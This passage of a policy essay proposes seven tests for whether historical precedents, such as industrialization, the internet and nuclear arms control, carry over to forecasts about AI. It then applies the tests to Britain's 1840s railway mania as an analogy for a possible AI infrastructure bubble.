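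Motive and ignorance can also work together, because someone who likes a lesson has little reason to look for a condition that would limit it. An article in War on the Rocks describes how strategists concluded from the American troop surge in Iraq that counter-insurgency would work in other countries. The surge had coincided with the "Sunni awakening", in which Sunni communities turned against al-Qaeda, and the article argues that American troops could not have consolidated their gains without it. It adds that policymakers and analysts often read history selectively to get the lessons they want.

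### Disagreements about how history works

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the dispute goes deeper than the choice of precedent. They leave aside whether AI will help or harm people and ask why some expect artificial general intelligence to transform society while others don't. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that they differ mainly on three questions:

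1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognize it?
2. Over what span of time is it reasonable to predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

In their view science can't settle any of these, so the disagreement is largely about how history works. One of their examples is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks each new technology builds on the last, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. Modis thinks that overall progress also follows an S-curve and that the present is near its middle. Data from the early part of an S-curve look much like exponential growth, so the same record can support both views.

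Neither Modis's curve nor the historian Henry Adams's includes institutions. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. Use is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis assumed that the causes of earlier growth would run out, so his curve could not include smartphones, cheaper connections or public spending on broadband. A century earlier, Adams had applied the growth pattern of coal output to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

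Fisher and Severini are persuasive about curves like these, but they overstate how much of the dispute evidence can't settle. The rapid rise in AI agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index is evidence about whether AI can do paid work, whatever anyone believes about the direction of history. They also say that transformationalists have to assume exponential progress, but steady progress could produce the same transformation later.

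Fisher and Severini also warn that if governments and companies believe in such a curve and think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first, and the race makes AGI more likely. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to have a larger part in the debate. The balloon experiment gives this some support, though a historian may know as little about AI models as AI developers know about the Factory Acts.

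## Tests of whether a precedent transfers

Few people know both the history behind a precedent and how AI works, so it helps to have a fixed list of questions to put to anyone who cites one. These seven are in the order in which to ask them:

1. Did the outcome happen as claimed, for whom and by when?
2. Where the technology came without the institution, did the outcome differ?
3. Does AI have a counterpart that does the same job?
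4. Would the counterpart act before the harm or the benefit arrives?
5. What happened in the other cases of the same class, failures included?
6. Does the opposing side's precedent pass the same tests?
7. Does the speaker use the precedent to predict, as a template, as a warning or to widen the options?

The list is a new combination of lessons from the six cases and three older ways of judging whether the past applies to the present. Nobody has yet measured whether people who use it make better forecasts.

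### Lists of likenesses and differences

The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who have to make decisions under pressure. They thought such officials too often jumped to what to do before they had worked out what was happening. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes their remedies, which include these steps:

1. Write down which facts about the present situation are known, which are unclear and which people merely presume.
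2. When someone offers an analogy, list its likenesses to the present situation and its differences from it.
3. Keep discussing the analogy unless the lists contain at least three of each.
4. State the odds on the expected outcome.
5. Ask what new evidence would change anyone's mind.

Neustadt and May called the last step "Alexander's question". In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix died of a swine flu that resembled the virus many doctors blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and a panel of experts favoured vaccinating the whole country. One of them, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them reconsider, such as the timing or location of new outbreaks. He never got an answer. The pandemic did not come, and the government stopped the programme that December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and some had developed a rare form of paralysis.

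Their best example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson thought the comparison worthless, according to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a blogger's summary of the book. The argument brought out several differences, but the United States would still have been attacking without warning, as Japan had. That similarity helped persuade Kennedy against a quick strike.

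People can also use a phrase without noticing the analogy in it. Jimmy Carter's staff believed that a new president could get almost anything done in his first 100 days. Neustadt and May saw this as an unexamined comparison with presidents who, unlike Carter, had swept their allies into Congress with them. Carter's team started a dozen things at once and had trouble finishing any. People can likewise say "AI arms race" without having compared the race in AI with an arms race.

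The lists don't show which entries matter. For the internet and AI, the similarities might be that both spread through software, that American companies lead in both, and that nobody needs a licence to start a business in either. The differences might be that a chatbot composes its own answers, that its failures can be dangerous, and that no rule makes cloud firms serve their rivals on equal terms. These lists satisfy the rule of three, but only someone who knows why the internet flourished can tell how much the lack of an equal-terms rule matters.

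### Support factors

Nancy Cartwright, sometimes writing with Jeremy Hardie, has examined this gap in public policy. Her *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) illustrates it with two nutrition projects. The first, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, taught mothers how to feed their children better and provided extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes.

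Bangladesh copied the design. After six years, according to Save the Children, malnutrition was as common in areas with the project as in those without it, although mothers in the project areas knew more about caring for children. This was partly because families often gave a child the project's food instead of its usual meals, and gave those meals to someone else. Many mothers also had little say over what the family ate. In rural areas, men did the shopping, and a mother-in-law who lived with the family ran the household.

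A mother who controls the food is one of the "support factors", or helping factors, that such a project needs. Cartwright sets out four requirements for carrying a result from one place to another:

1. The same causal principle holds in both places.
2. The support factors are present in the new place.
3. The policy amounts to the same cause there. Teaching mothers in Tamil Nadu meant teaching the person who controlled the child's food, but in Bangladesh it often did not.
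4. Every link between the cause and the effect holds. A British council that makes fathers attend parenting classes may inform them, but if it also humiliates them, some may become violent.

The third requirement also gives some reason for hope, because different things can serve the same function. Rol and Cartwright suggest in *Warranting the use of causal claims* that a nutrition project in Mayfair, a rich part of London, should probably teach the nanny. An enabling institution is one kind of support factor, so the AI counterpart of a past institution may look nothing like the original.

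According to Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, a policy can work in a new place even if only some individuals there have a complete set of support factors. The claim "AI will make people better off" could therefore be true in a country with strong unions and generous benefits but false in a country with neither.

### Carrying a causal effect to a new place

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat the same problem mathematically in *External Validity* (2014). In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for them. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

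Suppose the treatment cures 60 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older ones. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, it would cure 48 per cent of the city's population. If only 40 per cent of New Yorkers are young, it would cure 36 per cent there.

A small diagram shows when this weighting is legitimate. It has an arrow from "treatment" to "recovery", and arrows from "age" to both, because older people seek treatment more often and respond to it differently. A square represents whatever makes the two cities different, with an arrow from the square to "age".

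The diagram's most important feature is that no arrow runs from the square to recovery. Leaving that arrow out means assuming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If it were there, the results for each age group would no longer carry over. If the square pointed to every word, the cities might have no mechanism in common, and the trial in Los Angeles would be no help in New York.

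*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), an earlier paper on the same method, describes the task as deciding whether "commonalities override differences". Readers of Neustadt and May's lists have to judge this for themselves. The diagram settles it by showing where each difference acts, provided its arrows are in the right places.

In the diagram for a precedent, the technology replaces treatment, the institution replaces age and the outcome replaces recovery. The square points to the institution because AI has different institutions from the loom or the car. Leaving out the arrow from the square to the outcome means assuming that the institution would work as well for AI as it did before. For unions, that assumption fails if AI replaces most labour.

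### What leaving out an institution does to a forecast

If the assumption holds, the same weighting gives a forecast for AI:

P(O) = P(O|I)P(I) + P(O|not I)(1 − P(I))

O is the claimed outcome, and I means that the institution or a counterpart is in place early enough. P(O|I) is the chance of the outcome with the institution, and P(O|not I) is the chance without it.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a good outcome has a chance of 0.8 with the institution and 0.3 without it, and that AI has a 0.4 chance of getting the institution in time. Then:

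P(O) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50

Someone who cites the precedent but leaves out the institution would report 0.8, because the source case had the institution. The error is (1 − P(I)) × (P(O|I) − P(O|not I)), which here is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It shrinks as the institution becomes more likely or makes less difference to the outcome.

| Chance that the institution is in place in time | P(O) if it matters a lot (0.8 with it, 0.3 without) | P(O) if it matters little (0.8 with it, 0.7 without) |
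|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Leaving out American courts is harmless because P(I) is close to 1. The history of the calculator can also leave out the law, which made little difference.

Leaving out a harmful institution makes the forecast too pessimistic. Suppose workers had a 0.3 chance of gaining from machines under a ban on unions, and would have had a 0.8 chance without one. If the chance of such a ban today is 0.1, the chance that workers gain is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.75. A forecast based on the early factories that ignored the ban would put it at 0.3.

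Nobody can measure these probabilities for AI, but writing them down shows where people disagree. Suppose two people both accept 0.8 and 0.3, but the first gives Congress a 0.2 chance of acting in time and the second gives it 0.8. Their forecasts will be 0.4 and 0.7, and arguing about Congress would do more to resolve that difference than arguing about history.

### The seven tests in use

#### 1. Did the outcome happen as claimed, for whom and by when?

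A precedent can't support an argument if the outcome it is cited for didn't happen, and a timeline is often the easiest way to check. In August 1979 American officials learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and there were calls to break off arms talks. By late September it was clear that the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962, as *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* recounts. Whether machines made British workers richer also depends on the date. They did for the average worker by 1900, but much less so by 1830, and many hand-spinners who lost their trade never saw the gains.

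The choice of dates can also mislead, as with the handloom weavers' pay. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a starting year that gives it, so a useful test is to start the period ten years earlier or later and see how the result changes.

#### 2. Where the technology came without the institution, did the outcome differ?

This comparison provides the evidence for P(O|not I). American farms are the best example of the six cases, because few had mains electricity until the government began lending money for rural lines.

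Places that lack an institution usually lack other things too. Farms were far apart, and the Depression had left many farmers poor, so the loans can't explain the whole difference between town and country. For some institutions no such comparison exists, since nobody can observe a Cold War without arms treaties. A range is more honest in such cases. If the chance of a good outcome without the institution could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the forecast in the invented example runs from 0.50 to 0.74.

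#### 3. Does AI have a counterpart that does the same job?

One way to test a precedent is to describe what it did, then look for something in AI that does the same. The FCC's Computer Inquiries stopped the owner of the telephone lines from shutting out companies that depended on them. AI has no general rule of this kind, but models that anyone can download give companies some protection against being shut out.

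Whether a precedent transfers depends a lot on how broadly someone describes the institution's job. Almost anything will count as a counterpart if the job is "keeping the technology under control", but nothing will if it is "making AT&T lease its lines on published terms". Rol and Cartwright warn that too much detail hides what two cases have in common, while too little makes it impossible to say what to do in the new one. A useful description includes who the institution restrained or helped, and what would have happened without it.

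Comparing laws by name can also mislead. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers have no data on people's age, so they use language skills as a proxy. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will differ in age, and the treatment may affect them differently. A law's title is a similar proxy for what the law does. Two countries can both have an antitrust statute even though only one has judges willing to break up a company.

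#### 4. Would the counterpart act before the harm or the benefit arrives?

P(I) is the chance that the institution is working in time. An institution may start working long after a government announces it. Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819, but many owners ignored the law and Parliament appointed no factory inspectors until 1833, so 1833 is the relevant date for this test.

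How much a delay matters depends on whether people can repair the damage. Farmers who got electricity ten years late lost ten years of its benefits, but they did get it. A rule made after a dangerous model's weights have leaked can't retrieve the copies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the cases of the internet, consumer products and energy policy to argue that governments have early windows to act, which is a reason to ask when the windows for AI will close.

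This test can make acting quickly seem wiser than it is. Dickinson's objection that legislators know too little about a new technology is strongest in the early years, when the test favors action. Timelines from a slow-moving technology are also a poor guide to a fast-moving one. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was still useful when it came 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, but the same delay could be far too long for AI.

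#### 5. What happened in the other cases of the same class, failures included?

Green and Armstrong suspected that people tend to stop searching once they have an analogy that suits them. Lovallo and colleagues found that using a whole class of cases worked better than using a few familiar ones. Cortés's success, for example, looks less typical beside the many expeditions that failed.

The weak point is the choice of reference class, since different classes gave Freitas-Groff very different chances of human extinction. Cartwright adds that an average can mix situations where a cause helps a great deal with others where it does nothing or makes things worse. A forecaster can avoid this by selecting a few cases with institutions like those around AI, but then has more room to choose cases that favour a preferred conclusion. Writing down the selection rule before looking up the outcomes would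 help.

#### 6. Does the opposing side's precedent pass the same tests?

Most people examine an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion. Someone who rejects an "IAEA for AI" because nuclear inspections relied on American security guarantees should also ask what the early internet relied on. An optimist who answers the comparison with horses by pointing out that people have votes and property has accepted that institutions matter, and should also account for them when citing the history of industrialization.

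Opposing sides can use this test by exchanging precedents. Each side lists the institutions that the other side's precedent needed, estimates P(I) for each, and compares those estimates with the ones it gave for its own precedent.

Testing optimistic and pessimistic precedents side by side risks false balance. If both fail, neither is evidence, and the forecast has to rest on something else. Their failure doesn't make the chance of a good outcome one half. The two sides also don't always need equally strong precedents, because one may be predicting and the other only warning.

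#### 7. Does the speaker use the precedent to predict, as a template, as a warning or to widen the options?

This question comes last because a precedent that fails as a prediction may still be worth keeping. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* lists what historians can offer people facing a decision, including perspective, a stimulus to the imagination and clues about what is likely to happen. Different tests matter for each of the four uses.

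| Use | Tests that matter most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 to 6 | AI will make workers richer, as industrialization did |
| Template | 1 to 4, for the features that the institution deals with | Inspectors could count AI chips as they count nuclear material |
| Warning | 1, then 3 and 4 to see whether anything now prevents a repeat | A small force with local allies can overthrow a much larger society |
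| Wider options | 1, to check that people really tried or proposed it | An international body could own the most dangerous AI |

The American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology illustrates the last use. It failed, so it isn't evidence that a similar plan would work for AI. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, revive the idea because they think emerging technologies may need something as ambitious.

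A speaker can misuse this test by retreating to a weaker claim when challenged. "The internet flourished without much regulation, so AI will too" may become "I was only saying that light regulation is an option." The policy the speaker recommends usually shows which claim the argument depends on. Someone who cites the internet as a reason to override state AI laws is relying on a prediction that overriding them will turn out well.

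### Objections

A determined critic could find a reason to reject any precedent, because no two episodes are alike. Pearl and Bareinboim noticed a similar habit among researchers, who prefer listing what might go wrong to stating what would have to be true for a result to carry over. "Threats are safer to cite than assumptions", they write, because citing threats makes a person look prudent. But Cartwright points out that people can also err by rejecting policies that would have worked.

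The formula makes this kind of criticism harder, because a critic who names a missing institution must also say how much it mattered and how likely AI is to have it. In the invented example, accounting for the missing institution lowered the forecast from 0.8 to 0.5, which does not show that AI will turn out badly. Some precedents also pass the tests easily, such as past Dutch railways when used to estimate the cost of the next one.

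A long list of required institutions can make a precedent seem less likely to transfer than it is. If a precedent depended on five institutions and AI has a 0.8 chance of getting each, multiplying gives only a 0.33 chance of getting all five, and adding a sixth would lower it further. But this calculation assumes that the five are independent and that all of them are necessary. A government that passes one safety law is probably more likely to pass another, and one institution can sometimes do another's job.

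In *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues that some methods for applying a result to a new place require so much knowledge of that place that researchers could work out the answer from it alone. This problem, the "extrapolator's circle", would make the original study redundant. Khosrowi's *What's successful extrapolation* (2021) concludes that a good method must not require too much evidence and must keep the original result relevant.

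The seven tests partly avoid the circularity because they rely on facts anyone can check today, such as whether cloud firms have a duty to serve their rivals, rather than on AI's effect on the economy by 2050, which nobody can yet observe. Estimating how much such a duty matters still requires the precedent. That estimate assumes the duty would work as well for AI as it did for telephone lines. Only experience with AI could fully confirm this, so the forecast will be rough.

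#### Institutions as products of the technology

An optimist might say that the tests wrongly separate a technology from the institutions it brings about. Cars led to driving tests and factories led to factory inspectors, so on this view "technology made lives better" is a fair summary.

Pearl and Bareinboim's third example covers this case. A drug affects heart disease partly by changing something in the body, such as cholesterol. People in the new population may respond differently to the drug, so researchers need to find out how often it produces each cholesterol level there and use those shares as the weights. For AI, P(I) then becomes the chance that the spread of AI will lead people to build the institution in time, rather than the chance that AI has it now.

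Most industrial countries eventually regulated factories, which gives some reason for optimism here. But people campaigned for decades to get those laws, and such campaigns could be weaker if employers no longer need workers. If so, a high rate of institution-building after the loom, the car and electricity would be a poor estimate of P(I) for AI.

#### Whether AI is too new

According to *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), Neustadt and May held that even in a new situation there is always some past case to consult, as long as people understand how it resembles the present one and how it differs.

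Not every situation seems to have a precedent good enough to predict from. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram, a square points to whatever may work differently in the new setting. For a wholly new technology, the square would point to everything, so no past result would carry over. Anyone who believes AI is that new has to give up the reassuring precedents as well as the frightening ones, and can't use the record of past technologies to argue that AI will spread slowly or that people will adapt.

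The view that no precedent transfers to AI is probably wrong, and few people hold it consistently. Companies still lobby, governments still hide weapons programmes, and courts still take years to decide a case, so precedents about these things can transfer even if AI itself resembles nothing before it. Iraq's secret nuclear programme is good evidence that a state may conceal work from inspectors who look only where it invites them, but it is not evidence about how many chips a dangerous model needs.

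The objection is strongest for AI that could do nearly all human work or pursue goals of its own. No earlier machine has done either, so no source case shows how well courts, unions or treaties would work against it. In the formula, P(O|I) would then be as much of a guess as P(I).

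## The tests applied to the railway boom

Many people who think AI is in an investment bubble also expect the bubble to leave something useful behind. They usually cite Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, when investors lost a lot of money but the country gained a railway network. The seven tests came from other cases, so applying them to the railway mania is a fair way to check them.

In a post on social media, the emeritus professor Christopher May wrote that AI might resemble the railway boom, which he saw as both good and bad news. He noted that the boom "left a widespread & transformational infrastructure in place", but that shares quickly lost half their value and the economy suffered. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* is similarly hopeful that "the infrastructure and useful products may survive while companies collapse". Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May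 Be Written in Railroads' Past*, calls the parallels "pregnant with both warnings and lessons". The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed draws mainly a warning from the American railroads of the 1870s, and writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026) that AI spending leaves him "genuinely frightened".

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has defended "industrial" bubbles as less harmful than financial ones, and perhaps even good. The theory behind this, which Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, sets out, runs roughly like this:

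1. Competitors copy good ideas, so most of the benefit goes to customers. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept 3.7 per cent of the value of their ideas between 1948 and 2001.
2. Sober investors therefore put too little money into new technology.
3. In a mania they expect to keep far more of the benefit than they will, so they build more.
4. They lose money, but the public gains more than they lose.

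Morck (2021) argues in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* that manias can offset this chronic underinvestment. By Nordhaus's figures, everyone else gained 26 times as much as the innovators. But that is an average across new ideas, and it doesn't apply to each additional piece of construction. A second railway between two towns adds little for anyone if their traffic barely fills the first.

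### 1. What the boom left, and who paid

Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845. By autumn 1845, promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament, according to *Democratising Speculation* (Quinn and Turner, 2020). Construction peaked about two years later, when railways took 7 per cent of national income and half of all investment (FocusEconomics, *Railway Mania*).

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the mileage and the revenue per mile. Multiplying them gives the last column.

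| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

In six years the network grew 2.7 times and customers spent 74 per cent more on it. There was demand for the new lines, but not enough to cover their cost. Promoters had promised that a mile would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10 per cent before running costs. New lines cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000 to £1,500, or 2.5 to 5 per cent.

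Odlyzko cites an index of railway shares that fell 64 per cent between mid-1845 and the end of 1849, from 167.9 to 60.5. Ordinary shareholders, including Charlotte Brontë and her sisters, bore the loss, while lenders and holders of preference shares mostly did not. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that the records contained very few naive investors and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced people.

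The public had a real railway network by the early 1850s, but whether it was worth the price is less clear. William Quinn told Harford that funding railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. He and Turner call the bubble "much too wasteful to be considered useful". *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (List, 2026) points out that many of the lines Britain closed in the 1960s were duplicates or could never have paid for themselves.

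### The laws behind the track

People who cite the mania usually mention investors and rails. Parliament also had a large part in it.

| Institution | What it did for railways | Position of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private Acts of Parliament | Let a company buy land from owners who refused to sell | Developers mostly buy or rent land by agreement, and need local permission and power |
| Limited liability | Meant investors could lose no more than the price of their shares, when most businesses had no such protection | Nearly every company has it |
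| Limits on borrowing | Kept debts small beside share capital, so few companies went bankrupt | No similar limit on technology companies |
| Gauge Act, 1846 | Made most new passenger lines set their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, so trains could cross from one company's track to another's | No law, but one building can usually house chips from several makers |
| Safety and fare rules | Created inspectors in 1840. From 1844 new lines had to run a daily train at a penny a mile. An Act of 1889 led to compulsory safety brakes | Few rules on price or access |
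| Reorganization of failed lines | An Act of 1867 stopped creditors from seizing engines and wagons, and let a company settle its debts while trains ran | Bankruptcy law does this for most companies |

Parliament also helped to inflate the bubble. Quinn and Turner name the Railway Act of 1844 as the spark, because it suggested that railways could be very profitable. The government then set up a Railway Board to coordinate applications for new railways, but abolished it in 1845, at the height of the boom.

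### 2. Railways without the institutions

Australia's railways were useful without a law setting a common gauge, but less useful than they would have been with one. The colonies chose different gauges, so passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962.

Britain's railway mania of the 1860s provides a test of the financial rules. It added about as many miles of railway as the mania of the 1840s and ended in a banking crash in 1866. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, attributes it to opaque accounting and looser regulation. He told Harford that it was a disaster for investors and that the benefits to society may not have outweighed their losses. This suggests that the borrowing limits affected how much harm the bust did much more than whether track remained afterwards.

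Rate regulation is harder to judge. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, summarizes the American record as "Investors lost, but society won". In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he says society won partly because regulators made railroads charge reasonable rates, which let farmers keep most of what they gained from reaching new markets. But he also says the 1887 law had little effect for nearly two decades, and American farmers were shipping grain by rail long before then. Competition or the railroads' ignorance of farming may have protected farmers just as well.

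The most relevant comparison for Bezos's argument is with countries that had no railway mania. Much of Europe planned its main lines centrally and still got railways. Britain's mania is therefore not proof that a bubble was necessary, though it may have gotten some lines built sooner.

### 3. Counterparts, and an asset that wears out

Most of the railway boom's legal features have counterparts in AI, but the physical comparison is weaker. Trains still use main lines from the 1840s, and Kshirsagar puts the life of locomotives and wagons at 20 to 40 years. He puts the life of AI chips at one to three years, because hard use wears them out and better ones make them obsolete. His figure for chips is at the low end of estimates, since large cloud companies have typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The buildings and power connections should last for decades.

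An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that $60 of every $100 spent on a data centre buys chips that last five years, and $40 buys buildings and power equipment that last 30. If each loses value evenly, the share left after t years, up to the fifth, is:

0.6 × (1 − t/5) + 0.4 × (1 − t/30)

Of every $100, $60 remains after three years and $33 after five, when all of it is in the buildings and power equipment. A railway whose parts lasted 50 years on average would still have £90 of every £100 after five years. If the chips lasted three years, as Kshirsagar's upper figure implies, the data centre would have $36 left after three years.

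He concludes that two-year-old chips would be comparatively worthless after a crash. That is probably right for a company trying to catch up with Google, but a university or a hospital might be glad to have old chips at a tenth of the price if electricity were cheap enough. As Kshirsagar says, models that anyone can download would also remain available if their makers failed, although people would still need chips to run them.

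He also worries that the owners of AI infrastructure can keep more of the gains than railroads could. They set their own prices, can see which customers' applications succeed, and can launch competing ones. A railroad couldn't easily tell which farm was most profitable, let alone run it. If he is right, though, investors may make enough money to avoid a crash, and there will be no need to take comfort in the useful infrastructure a crash would leave behind.

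### 4. Whether help would come in time

The law of 1867 came some twenty years after the mania, but the delay did little harm to the track. Chips have a much shorter useful life. When the fibre-optic company Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, it took almost two years to emerge. Its cables were as good as before, but a chip with a five-year life would have lost about 40 per cent of that life in the same period. Bankruptcy law allows a company to keep its machines running, so the loss would be smaller if customers stayed.

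Limits on borrowing have to be in place before the crash, and AI companies are borrowing quickly. Four technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Ahamed puts the industry's spending at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of GDP, less than half the British railways' share at their peak. Much of the money still comes from profits and share sales, including the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November.

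But the debt is growing. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reported that a broader count of AI debt had already reached about $450 billion by 1 October. On 26 November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others.

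The Bank also estimated that the cloud companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, counting leases, guarantees and promises to buy as well as debt (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). Investors in the railway mania had similar commitments because they bought part-paid shares, putting down a deposit and owing the rest in instalments. Many had to go on paying for lines after share prices had collapsed.

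### 5. Other infrastructure booms

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, identified about 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, in which shares fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. These figures give a base rate for investors' losses, but not for how often what the booms left behind was useful. The evidence on that is limited to a few well-known cases.

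| Boom | Investors | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| British canals, 1790s | Some projects failed and prices fell | The canal network |
| British railways, 1830s | Those who held on made money | Early main lines |
| British railways, 1840s | Shares fell by 64 per cent | About 4,400 more miles by 1851 |
| British railways, 1860s | Heavy losses | About as much track again, of doubtful value for the money |
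| American railroads, 1865 to 1873 | A third of railroad bonds stopped paying interest within two years of the crash | A network that had doubled to 70,000 miles |
| Fibre-optic cable, 1990s | Several bankruptcies, and survivors lost 90 per cent or more | Cables, many still in use |
| American plank roads, 1840s and 1850s | Most companies earned little and gave up | Almost nothing |

The canal entry follows Havenlon Labs' *AI时代，重看历史上的那些泡沫* (2026), and the 1830s entry follows Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010). The fibre companies assumed that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year when it was only doubling, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Over five years, doubling multiplies traffic by 32, while tenfold growth would multiply it by 100,000. Global Crossing's shareholders got nothing, but Sharp (2026), in *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, notes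 that much of its network still carries data.

People tend to forget plank roads. Hundreds of companies in New York and other states laid wooden boards over muddy roads and charged tolls. Promoters expected the boards to last eight years or more, but they usually rotted in four or five, and the tolls didn't cover the cost of replacing them.

Six of the seven booms left something useful, but that 86 per cent can't be used as a base rate. Three of the six are British railways, and booms become famous partly because of what they leave. Roger Montgomery's *Lessons from past technology booms* has the same weakness. Montgomery, a fund manager, finds that about three-quarters of booms in general-purpose technologies led to decades of productivity gains, and expects AI infrastructure to "support decades of economic activity", but technologies are usually called "general-purpose" because they succeeded.

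The cases in the table seem to differ in whether what was built outlasted its owners. Earthworks, track and cable did, but planks did not. A data centre is partly like each. AlgorithmWatch's *Maybe there is no AI bubble* quotes the historian Frank Uekötter, who would ask what choices the buildings leave open and mentions that they could end up like the world's decaying Olympic stadiums.

### 6. The warning under the same tests

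The crash Ahamed describes did happen. By 1873 the banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a railroad to the Pacific, had raised only $14 million, and was lending the railroad his depositors' money. When his bank failed that year, the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days and railroad building came to a halt.

His article doesn't mention that the United States had no central bank or deposit insurance in 1873. Both exist now and would probably contain a similar panic. Railroads had also raised more than three-quarters of their money from bonds, a much larger share than AI companies have so far. His warning therefore also leaves out important institutions, and it is a weak basis for predicting another panic like the one in 1873.

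The railway boom is still a good warning, because a crash can hurt people without ruining banks. Quinn finds the 1840s reassuring because banks stayed out of railways and the bust had limited effects. The economist Paul Krugman writes that falling railway investment pushed Britain into "a nasty recession". Both can be true, since builders lose their jobs when construction stops, whoever financed it. Ahamed agrees with the optimists about the aftermath. He thinks the crash delayed the American network by about five years, and that railroads then drove growth for half a century.

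### 7. What the precedent is for

All the tests above apply when the railway analogy is used to predict that AI will leave useful infrastructure. The railway mania is a poor template, because a government that wants power lines or public computers can pay for them directly, as European states did for railways. The analogy does suggest further options, though. A government could plan now to buy surplus data centres after a crash and rent them to researchers.

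An investor who hears that society won in the 1840s may feel reassured, although the same history says that the investor lost.

### Verdict

The railway precedent applies in part. An AI bust would probably leave buildings, power connections and published models that people could use, but much less of the money would have gone into lasting assets than in the railway mania.

These probabilities are rough judgements, and they assume a crash that cuts AI investment by at least half. If new owners can take over failed sites quickly and get power and credit for new chips, I would put the probability that most of the data-centre capacity built before the crash, measured in megawatts, is still running computers ten years later at 0.9. If they can't, I would put it at 0.4. I would put the probability that they can between 0.5 and 0.85, which gives an overall probability of 0.65 to 0.83. The stronger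 claim, that as large a share of the spending stays in use as after the 1840s, seems only 5 to 15 per cent likely.

The tests could not settle whether fare rules or competition spread the railways' benefits, so they also leave open whether AI needs a counterpart to those rules. None of them covers how long an asset lasts, which turned out to matter more here than any law. Asset life came up under the third test only because a working bankruptcy court is little use if there is nothing left to save.

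A crash is also not certain. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, whereas before past busts, companies had built ahead of customers. Revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year, to about 2.7 times its present level, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

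Some evidence would move the estimates before any crash:

- **Rents for old chips.** If five-year-old chips still find paying users, the stronger claim becomes more plausible.
- **The first large failures.** A bankrupt site that has new tenants within a year would raise the estimate for I, and one that stands empty would lower it.
- **Power supply.** Permanent grid connections are worth more to a later owner than temporary generators.
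- **Debt.** If banks and private lenders take on much more of the financing, a crash is more likely to leave new owners without credit for chips.
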